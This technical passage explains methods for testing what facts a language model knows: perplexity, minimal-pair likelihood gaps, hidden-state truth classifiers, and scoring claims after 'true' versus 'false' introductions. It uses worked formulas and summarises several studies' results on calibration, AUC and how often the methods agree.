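If the loss is *ℓ* = 0.01 nats on each correct bit and *L* = 10 nats on the one wrong bit, the average loss per bit is 1.01 nats for a 10-bit string but only 0.02 for a 1,000-bit string. An error-free copy would average 0.01, so the longer string scores almost as well as a perfect one despite the mistake.

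Veličković and colleagues tested this with a small Transformer and with Gemma 3 4B, comparing a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the output too early.

The same arithmetic applies to a long paragraph with one wrong date, although their experiments do not involve true and false statements. Such a paragraph could easily have a higher average log-likelihood than a correct paragraph about an obscure subject. Comparing the paragraph that has the wrong date with its own true version avoids this problem.

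Their second argument concerns confidence. Imagine a model that always chooses between two answers, gives its choice a probability *p*, and is right with frequency *q*. Its average cost is then

$$-A = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has an average log loss of 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has an average log loss of 0.93, so the less accurate model has the better perplexity. The more confident model would need an accuracy of 87% to match the other's loss.

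To see whether this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On strings as short as those in training, accuracy and the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower perplexity were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, far longer than any in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest perplexities.

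Pair gaps have a different bias. In the same two-answer model, the gap is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) when the model is right and the negative of that when it is wrong, which gives

$$\bar{g} = (2q-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad d_z = \frac{2q-1}{2\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The mean gap therefore increases with confidence whenever the model is right more than half the time. It is 0.51 nats for a model with 80% accuracy and 70% confidence, but 0.92 nats for one with 60% accuracy and 99% confidence. In this example, the paired effect size $d_z$ depends only on accuracy and ranks the two models correctly, at 0.75 and 0.20. Real gaps vary more, but the example is a good reason to report pair accuracy or $d_z$ next to the mean gap when comparing models.

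### False statements as likely as true ones

Likelihood also can't separate true statements from false ones if a researcher chooses false statements to which the model assigns the same likelihood as the true ones. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* to test whether a model's internal activity still differs between true and false statements. They started from True-False, an older dataset whose false statements are often easy to reject, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

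For each true statement, they put every alternative answer in the dataset into the same template and measured the perplexity of each result. They kept the fact only if the true statement was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model had some knowledge of it. They then drew a false statement from those with perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring lower values. The false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones.

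A small neural network could still separate them using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Servedio and colleagues trained this classifier on all topics except one and tested it on the remaining topic. The table shows its accuracy for layer 16 of Llama 2 7B.

| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | Original | 82.8 |
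| Original | Matched on perplexity | 74.5 |
| Matched on perplexity | Matched on perplexity | 76.9 |

The averages combine topics with very different accuracies. When both training and testing used matched statements, accuracy was 93% for cities and 63% for animals. The other model, OPT-6.7B, reached at most 65% on average.

Hidden states evidently contain information about truth that the likelihoods of these statements do not show. But the selection rule makes likelihood look like a weaker test than it is. For every fact in the set, the model assigned the true statement a higher likelihood than about 90% of the alternatives, so the true statement would usually have had the higher likelihood if paired with a random alternative.

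The classifiers were much less useful for statements the models had written themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. The classifiers' average accuracy on these answers was at most about 59%. A hidden-state classifier is therefore a useful second test for minimal pairs, but not yet a reliable way to check a model's own answers.

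Marks and Tegmark found a pattern that may explain why hidden states help. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities differed in one direction when they were affirmative and in the opposite direction when they contained "not". In later layers, the two directions aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent close associations, such as that between Beijing and China, separately from truth. If so, a classifier trained only on affirmative statements could learn to detect association instead of truth, and adding negated statements to its training data should prevent this.

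### Scoring a claim after two introductions

Srey and colleagues offer the most general fix. They measure a claim's log-likelihood after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after the same introduction with "false" in place of "true", then take the difference.

Bayes' rule explains why this removes the claim's general likelihood. For a claim *y*, it gives

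$$P(y \mid \text{true}) = \frac{P(\text{true} \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(\text{true})}, \qquad P(y \mid \text{false}) = \frac{P(\text{false} \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(\text{false})}$$

The general likelihood *P*(*y*) appears in both expressions, so it cancels when one takes logarithms and subtracts:

$$\log P(y \mid \text{true}) - \log P(y \mid \text{false}) = \log\frac{P(\text{true} \mid y)}{P(\text{false} \mid y)} - \log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

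The last term depends only on how common true claims are, so it is the same for every claim and cannot change their order. What remains is the evidence that this particular claim is true. These invented log-likelihoods show the effect:

| Claim | After "true" | After "false" | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Albert Einstein was born in Ulm | −14.5 | −15.5 | 1.0 |
| Albert Einstein was born in Berlin | −14.2 | −13.9 | −0.3 |
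| Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau | −30.0 | −31.2 | 1.2 |

The false claim about Berlin has the highest likelihood after either introduction, because Berlin is a common word and Ngerulmud is a rare name. But if we rank the claims by the difference in likelihood between the two introductions, both true claims rank above it.

The derivation would be exact if the model's probabilities after each introduction matched the real distributions of true and false claims. In practice the match is only approximate, and the method works to the extent that the model expects different claims after each introduction. One reason to think it does is that false statements tend to appear near other false ones, as *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes.

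Srey and colleagues tested the score on 48,680 statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts. They used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and compared the score with nine others. The table shows the mean AUC over all eight languages and all the models.

| Score | Mean AUC |
|---|---:|
| Probability of "True" relative to "False" when asked | 0.694 |
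| Difference between two introductions | 0.689 |
| Perplexity | 0.644 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.644 |
| Which introduction gives the higher likelihood (yes or no) | 0.605 |
| Probability of "True" alone when asked | 0.591 |
| Four measures of the model's uncertainty | 0.552–0.567 |

Most of the gain came from comparing the likelihood after the "true" introduction with the likelihood after the "false" one. The first alone gave an AUC of 0.631, and the second alone gave 0.603.

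Asking the model whether the claim is true worked about as well on average as using the two introductions, but the results depended more on the type of model. Asking had an AUC of 0.782 in base models without a chat format and 0.550 in instruction-trained models with one, while the AUC for the two introductions fell only from 0.736 to 0.652. Asking is therefore the better choice for base models.

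The clearest advantage of the two introductions was calibration, with an average error of 0.115, compared with 0.206 for asking. But in six of the eight languages, one of the uncertainty measures had an even smaller error. The average is low largely because of Hindi and Thai, where the method separated true from false claims poorly and mostly gave confidences close to 50%. Such confidences are well calibrated when half the claims are true, but they barely help identify which ones are.

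Calibration also requires knowing roughly how many of the claims are true. When Srey and colleagues changed the share of false claims from half to an extreme such as 90%, the calibration error rose to about 0.4. Correcting for the actual share reduced it to as little as 0.04, and the AUC stayed the same throughout.

They also tried to improve the weak Hindi results by training small add-ons to Qwen-3.5-4B so that a Hindi claim's difference between the two introductions matched that of its English translation, without telling the model which claims were true. On held-out claims, the Hindi AUC rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 for English. Since the training did not include the tested claims, at least part of the weakness in Hindi probably came from how the model used its knowledge rather than from missing facts.

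The six topics come from the True-False dataset, which Servedio and colleagues criticised for its implausible false statements. More plausible ones could lower these AUCs. None of the topics is devoted to popular misconceptions. If most writers present a myth as true, the "true" introduction may raise its likelihood, and the method will then wrongly count the myth as true.

The method extends easily to minimal pairs, though Srey and colleagues did not test them. A researcher can subtract the difference for the corrupted statement from the difference for the true one. For the Einstein pair, this gives 1.0 − (−0.3) = 1.3, which is positive even though "Berlin" is the likelier word. The comparison takes four passes through the model per pair instead of two, and should reduce the influence of common names without any word counts.

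### How far different tests agree

With so many ways to test knowledge, two tests of the same fact can easily disagree. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, measured how often this happens. They applied six methods to the same models and multiple-choice questions, and each method had to decide whether the model knew the answer. One used the probability of the model's response, and another trained a classifier on hidden states. The other four relied on prompts:

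- asking for a confidence score
- asking the model to check its answer
- asking whether it needs more information
- adding "none of the above" to the options.

In the worst case, the confidence score and the "none of the above" method agreed on only 7% of the questions, when applied to Mistral 7B on a common-sense test. On an academic test, they agreed on 54% for the same model.

Part of this disagreement comes from the methods' different cut-offs for counting a question as known. If one method counts a share *a* of the questions as known and another a share *b*, they can agree on at most 1 − |*a* − *b*| of them. With shares of 95% and 10%, the maximum is 15%, even if both methods rank the questions in the same order. Zhao and colleagues report that the methods rejected very different shares of questions. Comparing the rankings would show how much disagreement remains without these cut-offs.

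The same method could also give different verdicts when Zhao and colleagues added spaces or typing errors, shuffled the answer options or put one worked example in the prompt, although none of these changes affects what a model has stored. For the method based on response probability, shuffling the options changed the verdict on 25% of the academic questions for Mistral 7B and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some methods were less consistent on a model with 70 billion parameters than on ones with 1 or 3 billion.

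The probability method can also give the same verdict on whether a model knows something when the model's answer has changed. With a worked example in the prompt, the method gave the same verdict on 99% of the questions for Mistral 7B. But among the questions the method counted as known both times, the model chose the same answer only 68% of the time.

None of the six methods compares a true statement with a corrupted version, so these figures do not measure the reliability of minimal pairs. Scoring fixed statements leaves no options to shuffle, but the choice of template and false answer can change the result in a similar way. Researchers can check this by scoring the same facts with a second template and a second set of false answers, then correlating the two sets of gaps. If the correlation is weak, the mean gap may still describe the model as a whole, but the individual gaps are poor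 evidence of which facts it has stored.
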